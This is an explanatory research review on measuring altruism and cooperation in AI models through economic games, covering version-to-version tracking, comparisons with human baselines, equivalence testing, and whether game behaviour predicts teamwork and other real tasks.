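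Differences between developers are just as hard to explain. Affonso suggests that constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles, makes Anthropic's models reason in a more consistent style than OpenAI's, but acknowledges that the data can't identify the cause. The two developers' models also differ in training data, size and much else.

Kaplan's experiment can support a causal claim because it varied only the share of harmful answers in the training data. Every copy of the model started from the same weights and trained on the same number of answers to the same questions. The comparison copy was also trained, on correct answers, so the extra training alone can't explain the difference. Training more copies on the same data with a different random seed gave similar results. Outsiders can't make this comparison with a commercial model because its developer normally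 releases only the final version.

Some developers of open models publish several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers can compare these to find the stage of training in which behaviour changed. Suppose a researcher runs the same dictator games on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and average giving falls from 45% to 20%. The change then happened during reinforcement learning. To find out which part of that stage caused it, the researcher would have to repeat the stage with one part removed, such as the rewards for negotiation tasks, and see whether giving still fell.

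An early checkpoint that has only learned to continue text may not follow the game's instructions, so its gifts may be no better evidence of altruism than those of the three weaker models in Johnson and Obradovich's study. The researcher should run the payoff control task at every checkpoint and start the comparison at the first one that passes. The results may not apply to commercial models, whose developers may train them very differently.

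### Running a series

The most urgent step is to test the old version while it is still available. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so researchers can no longer run it alongside its successors. When a provider announces a replacement, the researcher should run both versions on the same dates, with the same prompts and settings, and spread the tests over several weeks. Comparing new results with a figure from an old paper is a poor substitute, because the access method and the software that parses the model's answers may both have changed.

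Comparing each version only with the one before it lets errors build up. If each comparison has an independent standard error of three points, the total change over four successive comparisons has a standard error of six. An open-weight reference model limits this problem because researchers can keep its weights and run it in every round of tests. If the reference model's giving jumps from 30% to 40%, something in the test has probably changed, and researchers should find out what before interpreting any other result.

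Where possible, the reference model should run on the same hardware and software each time. Kaplan found that an unmodified open-weight model's scores varied by up to about three points between servers. A stable reference model can't rule out a change on a commercial provider's side, because its requests never pass through that provider's systems. To check for such a change, the researcher has to repeat the test on the same commercial version.

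The researcher should keep a core set of games identical throughout the series, including the wording and the order of options. Published items may leak into training data, so the researcher will sometimes need to add or replace items, and should run the old and new ones on the same model versions at least once. If every version gives six points more on the new items, a six-point rise at the switch is not evidence that the models changed. If the gap differs between versions, no single correction will work, and the researcher should start a new series.

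Besides the details in Lin's workflow, the researcher should record the model name requested, the version reported in the provider's response, the route the request took, and anything a client program added to the prompt. The researcher should also record the number of reasoning tokens, not just the reasoning setting, because a model may not use the reasoning it is allowed. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning in 96.5% of requests at the low setting.

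Reports should give differences between conditions alongside average giving. Suppose version A passes 30 tokens when each is worth a third of a point to the recipient and 50 when each is worth three points, while version B passes 45 and 65. Version B gives more in both conditions, but both versions give 20 more tokens when each is worth more to the recipient. If version B had passed 55 in both conditions, its average would still be 15 tokens higher than version A's, but its giving would no longer depend on how much each token was worth to the recipient.

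The smallest change worth reporting depends on what the agent does. If an agent manages $1 million for a client, giving away an extra five percentage points costs the client $50,000, so a business might reasonably want to detect a change of that size or smaller. A study of broad trends could set the threshold at ten points and use the money saved to test more models. Researchers should use the variation between dates in a pilot study to check that the planned test can detect the chosen change. They should also choose the main comparisons in advance, because a test at the 5% level will flag, on average, one in every 20 comparisons where nothing has changed.

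## Comparing AI agents with human baselines

Comparing versions of a model can show that one gives 12 percentage points more than another, but not whether either gives a lot. Researchers need a reference point outside the series to judge that, and most use published results from people. Those results depend on the game, the sum at stake, the partner and the participants, so a model can match or differ from a human average for reasons that have little to do with altruism.

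### The usual human values

Most human baselines come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) summarised about 25 years of dictator experiments. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) used 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, and *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) covered 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. The table shows the values that Bin Tareaf used for SILICA, his test of twelve small open-weight models (*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*).

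| Game | Human baseline | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 28% of the sum given | Engel |
| Ultimatum game | 40% offered, 16% of offers rejected | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
| Trust game | 50% sent, 37% of the available amount returned | Johnson and Mislin |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in 20% to 50% of choices | Mengel |
| Public goods game | 50% of the endowment contributed in round one, 15% in round ten | Bin Tareaf |

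In a trust game, the experimenter triples the money an investor sends to a stranger. If the stranger returns 37% of the tripled amount, the average share, the investor gets back about $1.11 for every dollar sent, a gain of only 11 cents.

The baseline for the prisoner's dilemma is a range instead of an average because cooperation depends so much on the payoffs. Cooperation rates in individual studies run from 5% to 97%. Mengel separates the risk of cooperating alone from the temptation to defect against a cooperator. Risk best explains differences in cooperation between one-round games, and temptation best explains differences between games with a fixed number of rounds.

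With the common prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. If the lone cooperator got 0.9, defecting would still always earn more points, but Mengel's result suggests that people would cooperate more in a single round. In a summary for the LSE, Mengel gives the example of a game show in which a contestant whose partner steals the jackpot gets nothing whether they cooperate or defect, so cooperating carries no risk. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* analyses a game of this kind, in which contestants cooperated 50% of the time. Researchers should therefore compare a model with people who faced similar payoffs.

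### How much people vary

Human giving also changes with details that an AI study may not reproduce. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that when more money is at stake in ultimatum games, proposers offer a smaller share and responders reject fewer offers. Inexperienced players offer more than experienced ones. A model that starts every run in a fresh context carries over nothing from earlier runs, so the closest human comparison is with first-time players.

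People give roughly half as much in the dictator game when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. A drop in average giving from 28% to 14%, for example, would be almost three times SILICA's five-point tolerance for differences between a model and people. But in trust games, Johnson and Mislin found no significant effect of this kind of anonymity.

The available options also affect giving. Some dictator games let players take money from the recipient as well as give it. Engel reported that the option to take made no significant difference, but when Zhang and Ortmann checked his analysis in 2014, they found that it substantially reduced giving. Johnson and Obradovich's prompt for text-davinci-003 instead left out the option of giving zero, so the model's giving resembled that of people who usually choose from a different set of options.

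The evidence on culture is less consistent. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders behave differently across regions while proposers don't, and that standard measures of culture mostly don't explain the difference. *Social preferences across different populations* describes an apparent conflict in findings from the dictator game. People give more where markets play a larger part in daily life, but Engel found that they give less in more developed countries, where markets usually play a larger part. Results from the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon led Henrich (2000) to question whether people everywhere make economic decisions in the same way.

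Bin Tareaf acknowledges that most of the experiments behind SILICA's baselines used university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. A model whose behaviour differs from these baselines may still behave like people elsewhere.

### Matching the rounds, the pay and the partner

SILICA's models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but its human range also draws on one-round games. People cooperate more when they will meet the same partner again. *Correlates of Cooperation* reviews two experiments that compared ten rounds against one partner with ten single rounds against different partners. Cooperation started at 50% to 60% with one partner, then fell steeply to about 20% by the end. With changing partners, it started at 20% to 30%. In *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, people playing repeated games cooperated 40% to 60% of the time until the last round.

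A model that cooperated 55% of the time over ten rounds would therefore fall outside SILICA's range while behaving much as people do in the same game. The problem didn't affect SILICA's conclusion much, because none of the models it tested came close to that rate. Ten cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two 7% or less.

Human baselines for repeated games also depend on practice. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For several days, the first defection in a typical game came earlier and earlier, but its timing stabilized after about a week. About 40% of the players kept cooperating even when this significantly reduced their own payoffs. A researcher would get a different human baseline from the first day than from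 the third week, even with the same people and payoffs.

Mixing up experimental designs can make AI agents appear to match humans when they don't. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open-weight models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment.

| Player | Cooperation with one partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
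|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |

With one partner, Phi cooperated half as often as people, whose rate was 56.1%. Gao and Raffo describe Phi's rate as relatively close to the human comparison, but the human rate it almost equals is the one with changing partners. People cooperated less when partners changed, whereas Phi cooperated more.

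Even the matched comparisons in this experiment are inexact. Only the people earned money for their points. The prompt told each model that it was a human with limited ability to calculate and that its only goal was to maximise its total points. In the condition with changing partners, the model actually played against an agent with no memory.

Payment is hard to match exactly because nobody knows what it means to a model, but researchers can at least match the payment procedure. Johnson and Mislin found that people send less in trust games when the experimenter pays only a random selection of participants. Researchers who save money by paying out on one run in 100 should therefore look for a human study that also paid at random.

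They also found that people send less when they play with a simulated partner. If a model plays with another AI and the baseline comes from people playing with people, the comparison changes both the chooser and the recipient. Suppose people give 28% to a person and 15% to an AI, while a model gives 40% to a person and 45% to an AI. The model's gifts to AIs are then 17 points higher than people's gifts to people. With the same recipient for both, the gap is 12 points for a human recipient and 30 for an AI. A study that can afford to recruit people should measure all four combinations of chooser and recipient, and one that can't should give the model a human recipient.

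### The same average from different behaviour

A human average of 28% comes from many people, while a model's average comes from many replies by one model. The human average could result from everyone giving 28%, or from half giving 56% and half giving nothing. With $10 to divide, every recipient gets $2.80 in the first case, while half the recipients get nothing in the second.

In dictator games where people give about 20% of the money on average, roughly a third give nothing and a fifth give half. An agent that gave exactly 20% every time would match the human average but behave differently from most people.

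Researchers often compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers in one distribution would have to move, on average, to match the other. If everyone in one group gives 28%, while half of another group gives 0% and half gives 56%, each answer in the first group would have to move by 28 points to match the second. The distance is therefore 28 points, even though the two groups have the same average.

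Even if a model's choices have the same distribution as people's, that distribution means something different. When a third of people give nothing, presumably some people usually keep everything and others usually share. A model that gives nothing in a third of its replies has a one in three chance of doing so on each new run. The same agent may therefore treat two recipients differently purely by chance, and a user can't avoid the selfish replies by choosing a different individual.

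### Testing for equivalence

Researchers often report that a model "did not differ significantly" from people. With little data, this is true of almost any model, because a wide margin of error can hide a large difference. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the true difference is smaller than a threshold chosen beforehand.

Take a human baseline of 0.28 and a margin of 0.05, the values SILICA uses for the dictator game. A model counts as equivalent if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 0.23 and 0.33. Suppose the model gives 0.305 on average, with a 90% interval from 0.27 to 0.34. Its standard error is

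0.035/1.645 ≈ 0.021

The model's average is only 0.025 above the human one, or 1.2 standard errors, so the difference isn't significant. But the model doesn't pass the equivalence test either, because the interval extends past 0.33, which is only 1.2 standard errors above the model's average. The data do rule out giving of 0.23 or less, which is 3.5 standard errors below the model's average. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the model's giving is close to the human average.

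More data could settle the question. If the average stayed at 0.305, about twice as many independent observations would narrow the interval enough to fit within the equivalence range. A model can also differ significantly from people and still be equivalent to them, if the difference is smaller than the researcher cares about. A model with an average of 0.30 and an interval from 0.29 to 0.31 is an example.

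This calculation treats the human figure of 0.28 as exact, which is reasonable for an average over many experiments but not for the result of a single small experiment. If the figure came from 50 people whose gifts had a standard deviation of 0.25, its standard error would be about 0.035, larger than the model's. The 90% interval for the difference would then run from about −0.04 to 0.09, and collecting more data from the model would not bring it inside the margin. Three of the seven human values in Bin Tareaf's study come from one experiment each.

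### Where SILICA's models matched people

Most of SILICA's models matched people at the start of a public goods game, but almost none did on the other measures. First-round contributions were equivalent to the human value, using a margin of ten percentage points, in eight of the eleven models with enough data. By the last round, none of the eleven matched the human value. None of twelve models matched it in the dictator game, and only one of twelve made equivalent offers in the ultimatum game. The table shows a selection of the results, in per cent.

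| Player | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–50 | 50 | 15 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 57 | 79 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 50 | 99 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 55 | 97 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95 | 15 | 0 | 49 |

The first-round matches are weaker evidence of human-like behaviour than they look. Half is an obvious number to contribute, and Qwen3-14B contributed half in the first and last rounds of every run, whereas the human 50% is an average over people who contribute very different amounts. The margin was also wide. Qwen2.5-7B passed at its edge with a contribution of 40%, and only about half of the eight would have passed with the five-point margin that SILICA applies to the dictator game.

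Qwen2.5-14B's ultimatum offers have the same weakness, matching the human average but varying much less than human offers do. They averaged 40% in every run of 50 games, with almost no variation, which suggests that the model offered nearly the same share each time.

The last-round failures are more informative because they concern how behaviour develops. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell, as people's usually do, but they started far below people's and ended at zero. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple script, based on earlier experiments with people, that contributes more when others do. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, closer to the human path than those of any language model.

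The models also responded to punishment differently from people. In human experiments, contributions rise when players can pay to reduce the earnings of others. In SILICA, the same option lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment. A researcher who relied on such agents to predict the effect of a new rule could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

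A model that resembles people in one game may not resemble them in another. In the 11–20 game, Qwen3-32B came closest to the distribution of people's choices, with a Wasserstein distance of 6% of the range, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B. But Qwen3-32B was among the models furthest from people in first-round contributions.

These are small models, and the results don't show how frontier models compare. Running SILICA's games on current commercial models would be useful, particularly over several rounds.

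### Typical answers and human variation

The best-known early comparison is *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, by Qiaozhu Mei, Yutong Xie, Walter Yuan and Matthew Jackson (PNAS, 2024). It compares chatbots with people in several games, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. Ma cites it as evidence that models are sometimes fairer than human participants in the dictator game.

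Mei and colleagues' test draws one answer from a model and one from a person, and asks which is more common among people. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, reused the test and explain why a high score can mislead. If p(a) is the share of people who choose answer a, the model's score is the probability that

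p(model's answer) > p(person's answer)

Suppose 40% of people give nothing, 35% give half and 25% give a quarter. A model that always gives nothing never loses, because that is the most common choice, and it wins the 60% of the time that the person gives something. A randomly chosen person playing against another wins 33% of the time. By this measure, the model is more human than a randomly chosen person, although it shows none of people's variation and gives less than they do on average.

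Saxena and colleagues found something like this when they tested eight language models, two of them at more than one reasoning setting. Several beat the human score because they concentrated on the most common answers. The researchers also tested ten decision models, a new type of AI model that gives a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Across the games, the four leading decision models scored lower on the Turing test than every language model, but their answers were spread more like people's. Their Wasserstein distance from people was significantly smaller in 79 of 80 comparisons.

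Some of that advantage may come from spreading probability widely. People's answers in these games are sometimes close to evenly spread, and choosing at random did well on the same measure, though the four leading models did significantly better. A 30% probability of giving nothing could also reflect a model's uncertainty about what to do, rather than an estimate that 30% of people are selfish.

Not all human variation is worth reproducing. Saxena and colleagues also used a field experiment in which job applicants chose between working arrangements at different wages. An estimated 25% to 30% of the applicants weren't paying attention and chose at random, whereas nearly all the models almost never chose at random. A model that perfectly matched the raw human data would have to reproduce these random choices too.

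### Tuning models to resemble people

In Ma's dictator games, assigning models human personas was not enough to produce human-like giving. Ma compared the models' gifts within model families, between families and with people's gifts.

Fitting the prompts to data works better. Manning and Horton started with descriptions of different levels of strategic reasoning and searched for the mixture with which GPT-4o best reproduced the choices of fewer than 200 people in the 11–20 game. They then tested this mixture on other versions of the game. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types could sometimes fit one version but failed on others.

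In four new games with newly recruited players, the prompts based on strategic reasoning reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with an unprompted model. In a sample of 1,500 further games, the prompted model assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the unprompted model did in the average game. It also predicted choices better than two standard methods from game theory. This is good evidence that tuning can capture something general about how people play, at least in games of strategic reasoning, but it doesn't show that the same method would reproduce altruism.

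Another approach is to fine-tune the model itself to predict human behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with language models in 2025, as did Akaash Kolluri and colleagues. Saxena and colleagues tested decision models without such tuning and recommend fine-tuning them too.

If a researcher selects prompts until a model gives 28%, the result shows how well the selection worked, not how the model treats others when a customer uses it with an ordinary prompt. A model tuned this way is suitable for predicting how people would respond to a new tax or a new game, but not for tracking an AI agent's own behaviour.

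Tuning each model version to the human average could hide the change that the researcher is tracking. For example, if untuned giving falls from 45% to 20% between two versions, both will give about 28% after tuning. The main series should therefore use untuned models. If the researcher also runs tuned models, they should report how much tuning each version needed, because a version that needs 60% generous personas to reach 28% has a different starting point from one that needs 20%.

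### Choosing what to compare with

Human baselines give readers a familiar scale. They also matter in practice because people who deal with an AI agent may expect it to behave like a person. Someone used to offers of about 40% in the ultimatum game would be badly prepared for GPT-5 mini's average offer of 7.5% in Araujo and Uhlig's experiments.

A human-like score isn't necessarily a good one. People give less when nobody can identify them, and most users would presumably prefer an agent that doesn't. A score inside the human range doesn't show human-like reasoning either. In Bin Tareaf's study, a simple learning rule that favours moves that have worked before cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds. That was within the human range, while all twelve language models fell outside it.

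If the question is only whether an agent gives anything up, the selfish prediction is a better reference point than a human baseline. In a dictator game, this prediction is zero giving in every country and year, and it needs no human sample. But it can't show whether giving 10% is a lot or a little, and it is less useful in repeated games, where the most profitable strategy depends on the partner. Simple scripted players make a useful comparison there, because a script that reproduces a model's choices may explain them more simply than altruism does.

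An earlier version of the same model is the natural baseline for detecting change. It avoids most of the mismatches between human and AI designs, since both versions can receive identical prompts, payoffs and partners. But it doesn't establish how a model should behave, so a version that gives as much as its predecessor may have the same faults.

When an agent acts on someone's behalf, the most important baseline is what its users want, but there is little evidence about that. A model that gives 50% in a dictator game does what Niszczota and Antoniou's participants considered most appropriate, but it gives 22 percentage points more than people give on average. Those participants were also bystanders, not the agent's users. A better baseline would come from asking users, before they see any results, how much of their own money the agent should give away and when it should stop cooperating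 with someone who exploits it.

Comparing an agent with several baselines takes little extra work once the data exist. If a new version gives 40% in a dictator game and its predecessor gave 45%, the researcher can report that it gives 40 percentage points more than a selfish player, 12 more than the average person and 5 less than the version it replaces. If its users wanted it to give no more than 10% of their money, it gives 30 points too much.

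## Testing whether game behaviour predicts behaviour elsewhere

A company whose agent negotiates contracts has little reason to care how the agent divides 100 tokens with a stranger, unless that helps predict how it will negotiate. The prediction can fail in several ways. A model may be generous in one game and selfish in another, leaving no single trait to predict from. It may behave consistently across games but describe itself inaccurately. Or it may treat others the same way in every game but differently in real work. Researchers have compared models' behaviour across games and with the models' self-descriptions, but they have only begun to compare it with behaviour in realistic tasks.

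### Generous choices and selfish play

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether the preferences that models show in simple choices also explain what they do in social dilemmas. Three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) each completed 15 choice instruments, ten of which researchers already use with people. In most of the 220 decisions, the model chose how to divide tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In the others, it weighed tokens against an environmental benefit.

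The same models played three games of one to five rounds, receiving 10 tokens per round. The first was a public goods game. In the second, a collective-risk dilemma, players might lose part of what they had kept if they contributed too little in total. In the third, players drew on a shared resource that could collapse. The partner was a script, and the prompt included its rule, such as copying the model's last move. Abels and colleagues sampled 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times.

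They described both kinds of behaviour with one utility function:

U = M · [(1 − w) · X + w · Y] − q · |X − Y| + v · E

Here X is the model's own total, Y the partner's and E the environmental outcome. The weight w on the partner's payoff is the one used earlier for fixed choices, and M, q and v set the relative importance of money, the gap between players, and the environment, respectively.

Without a persona, all three models had a w of about one half in the choice instruments and close to zero in every game. They also gave the environment less weight in the games. The payoff gap mattered little in either setting.

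The difference in w is large enough to reverse a model's behaviour. In the least favourable public goods scenario, a model that contributed a token lost 0.475 tokens and gave its partner 0.525, so contributing was worthwhile for any w above 0.475. Ignoring environmental effects and scenarios with unequal returns, a model with a w of one half should have contributed everything every time. A model with a w near zero should have contributed only to get its partner to contribute later.

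Poor planning can't fully explain the difference. Abels and colleagues used the preferences from the choice instruments to predict moves in final rounds, when there was nothing left to plan for. Every model earned more for itself than predicted in every game. The models may have put less weight on a script's earnings than on a passive recipient's, or they may have recognised a textbook dilemma. Each game also had only one description, so part of the difference could come from wording.

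### Separating preferences from mistakes

Estimating w from a game is harder than estimating it from a single choice, because a move also depends on how well the player plans. Suppose a player can take a token from a shared pool now, or leave it there so that both players earn a token next round. A player that looks ahead and puts any weight on the other player leaves the token. But a player that considers only the current round takes it, even if its w is one half. A researcher who assumed perfect planning would conclude that this player was completely selfish.

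Other mistakes can look like generosity. A selfish player that chooses its contribution at random from 0 to 10 tokens in a fifth of its rounds contributes an average of one token per round. A player that contributes early because its partner rewards contributions, and continues out of habit, also contributes in the last round.

Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences and mistakes together. In simplified form, the probability of choosing action a is

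P(a) = (1 − e) · exp(βV(a) + hR(a)) / Σ exp(βV(a′) + hR(a′)) + e/11

where the sum runs over all 11 possible moves. V(a) is the value of the action, and β is how closely the model follows those values. R(a) is 1 if the action repeats the previous move and 0 otherwise, h is the strength of the habit, and e is the chance of a purely random choice. The value V depends on two further estimates, which are how often the model considers only the current round and how heavily it discounts later ones.

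This version was better than one that assumed nearly perfect planning at predicting choices in scenarios left out of the fitting. It can't always separate preferences from mistakes, though, because a low contribution may fit either a low w or a short planning horizon.

### How far the games agree

Abels and colleagues also applied the whole model fitted in one game, including the mistakes, to another game without adjusting it. The model usually predicted the chosen move at least as accurately as a benchmark that was given the agent's instructions and assumed perfect planning. Models fitted in the collective-risk dilemma predicted behaviour in other games best, perhaps because that game shares features with both of the others.

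This transfer test used 23 agents with persona instructions rather than the uninstructed models. The personas ranged from caring only about one's own earnings to caring only about the partner's, so only a very uninformative game would fail to detect the differences. The result is good evidence that games can detect strong instructions, but weaker evidence that they can rank ordinary models. Even strong instructions didn't always have consistent effects across games. Agents instructed to care only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.98 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

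Behaviour may be more consistent between closely related games. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation Improves Behavioural Alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a game in which players take turns to pass or take a pot. Behaviour varied more between models than between versions. GPT-5.1 was still sensitive to the ending. It always passed in one version but became much more likely to take in the second half of the other.

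### Changing several games from inside one model

Zhang and colleagues looked for a common cause of generous behaviour inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which have recognisable meanings. They found the features that differed most between dictator-game prompts that cast the model as generous and those that cast it as selfish. They then combined 655 of these features into one adjustment and applied it to prompts without a persona.

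Strengthening the adjustment raised average investment in the trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, and reversing it lowered investment to 2.8%. Public goods contributions and ultimatum offers moved in the same directions. Answers to three number puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment didn't simply raise or lower every number.

This is good causal evidence that one set of features can influence this model's behaviour in several games, but it doesn't show that those features represent altruism. The features came from prompts containing words such as "generous" and "selfish", so strengthening them may work much like adding "generous" to the prompt, which would probably affect any game about sharing. Responders in the ultimatum game also demanded larger offers after the adjustment. A responder that put more weight on the proposer's payoff would have accepted smaller offers, so a norm of equal division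 fits the results better than altruism does.

Some internal features shared across games may be active because the model recognises an experiment. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) found that features for game theory concepts and for descriptions of research procedures were active while models played the ultimatum game. Such features could make a model behave similarly across games without affecting its behaviour in ordinary work.

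Behaviour in one game may also be a poor predictor of behaviour in another, even when the same influence affects both. Without any adjustment, Llama gave away 46.4% in the dictator game but invested only 16.4% in the trust game. In Li and Shirado's experiments, OpenAI's o1 similarly gave generously but rarely contributed in the public goods game. Together with Abels and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that a model's choices with a passive recipient can overstate how generous it will be when the other player can also act.

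### What models say about themselves

Asking a model how altruistic it is would take less work than testing it. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared how altruistic 24 models claimed to be (77.5%) with how altruistically they acted (65.6%). The two percentages aren't comparable, so the gap between them doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the models overestimate their altruism.

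The first figure comes from 15 statements that models rated from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 5.65, which Andric converted to 77.5% using (5.65 − 1)/6. The second is the share of altruistic answers in 17 scenarios with two options each. A rating of 5.65 doesn't imply that a model expects to choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. Easier scenarios would have raised the second figure and might have closed the gap without any change in the models.

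The ratings are also easy to inflate, because only three statements were worded so that agreement counted against altruism. A model that answered 7 throughout would score 80%. This could plausibly happen, since *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites research in which models agreed even with statements that conflicted. The scenarios asked the model to advise a friend, for example on whether to keep $100 or donate it all. The model gives up nothing by recommending that somebody else make a sacrifice, so its advice isn't altruism as defined here.

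The correlation between how much altruism the models claimed and how often they chose the altruistic option was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.66, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. To test whether models overestimate their own altruism, a researcher could ask each one to predict its answers to the same scenarios, as Andric recommends.

Specific questions about what a model intends to do seem to predict its behaviour better than general personality questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, though not on altruism. When models described their intentions for a task and then did it in the same conversation, the correlation between intentions and behaviour averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. Answers to broad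 personality questions predicted almost nothing. For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared when the description and the task were in separate conversations, which suggests that the models had been following their earlier answers. A self-description is therefore more convincing if the model gives it in a different conversation from the task.

### How well the games predict what people do

Human experiments also give reason for caution. Levitt and List argued that games may overstate generosity outside the laboratory, partly because participants know that someone is watching. In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez found that people's choices in several games explained little of how the same people responded to real requests for help or donations, or of how they reported behaving in the past.

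A different doubt comes from the finding that dictators give less when they can also take money, for which Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2007 experiment by John List. This would be odd if gifts expressed a stable concern for the recipient, because anyone who wanted to give still could. Nicholas Bardsley, who reported a similar result in 2008, suggested that giving may be an artefact of the experiment, because participants who can only give or do nothing may infer that they are supposed to give. A language model could draw the same inference from its prompt.

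Defenders of the games reasonably reply that people may be following a real norm that depends on the options available, so a change in giving doesn't prove that the original gifts were meaningless. Colin Camerer, in a response to Levitt and List, argued that laboratory and field results usually agree when the two situations closely match. A single request for help is also a noisy measure of generosity, since a generous person may refuse because they are in a hurry.

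Some games do predict important behaviour. Dean Karlan found that Peruvian borrowers who returned more in a trust game were more likely to repay their loans. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found that Brazilian fishers who contributed more in a public goods game used equipment that did less damage to shared stocks. In both cases, people faced much the same problem in the game as in the situation it predicted. This suggests that researchers should choose games that resemble the work an AI agent will do.

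### From games to teamwork

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran the most direct test with AI agents in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They put 41 open-weight models through six group games. Then, in 17,388 runs, they had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports while drawing on a shared budget. The table shows how many percentage points the reports' scores changed for each additional standard deviation of a behaviour in the games, after adjusting for model size and several benchmarks.

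| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| More contributed to avoid a collective loss | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| More withdrawn to improve one's own part of a joint product | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| More taken from a common pool | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 |
| More taken from a common pool when players can punish | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
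| More contributed to the group in a public goods game | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles "robustly predict" performance, but the signs of the associations make it hard to say which profile is best. Higher public goods contributions, the measure closest to altruism, were associated with less accurate and less complete reports.

The joint-product game is the only one in which withdrawing more went with worse reports on all three measures. But withdrawing more isn't clearly selfish, because players pay for what they withdraw and their groups need them to withdraw enough. If each of the ten players withdraws 6 units, both groups succeed and everyone gains 14, but if each withdraws 5, both groups fail and everyone loses 5.

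The effects are probably also less certain than they look. Game scores differ only between models, so there are at most 41 independent data points for estimating the effects of six game scores and five other model characteristics. The published prediction equation has no term for any remaining differences between models, which makes its intervals too narrow. The two common-pool games also have large, opposite effects on quality. For a model one standard deviation above average in both, these mostly cancel, leaving a net effect of 13 points. Kumar and colleagues present their results as associations, not causes, and a replication on new models would show how many can be reproduced.

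A realistic task also has to show whether agents that fail to cooperate are unwilling or unable. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested this with a task in which ten agents needed information from one another and lost nothing by sharing it. In one version, software made every request, so the result depended mainly on whether agents shared. In another, software answered every request, so the result depended on whether agents could do the rest of the task. Four of the models were also in Affonso's study, so their behaviour in this task can be roughly compared with their cooperation in games.

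| Model | Cooperation in games | Task score, requests automated | Task score, sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The task scores are percentages of what perfect play would achieve. GPT-5 Mini was clearly able to do the task but was the least cooperative model in both settings. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated most in the games but did badly in both versions of the task, so its low score is weak evidence about its willingness to cooperate. Four models are too few to establish a correlation.

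### Incentives, markets and training

Preferences that predict a model's choices may not affect how well it does a task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups of people. Preferences estimated from some of these choices predicted 94% of the others. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of blind comparisons with texts written for a less preferred one, which is indistinguishable from chance. Directly urging a model to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

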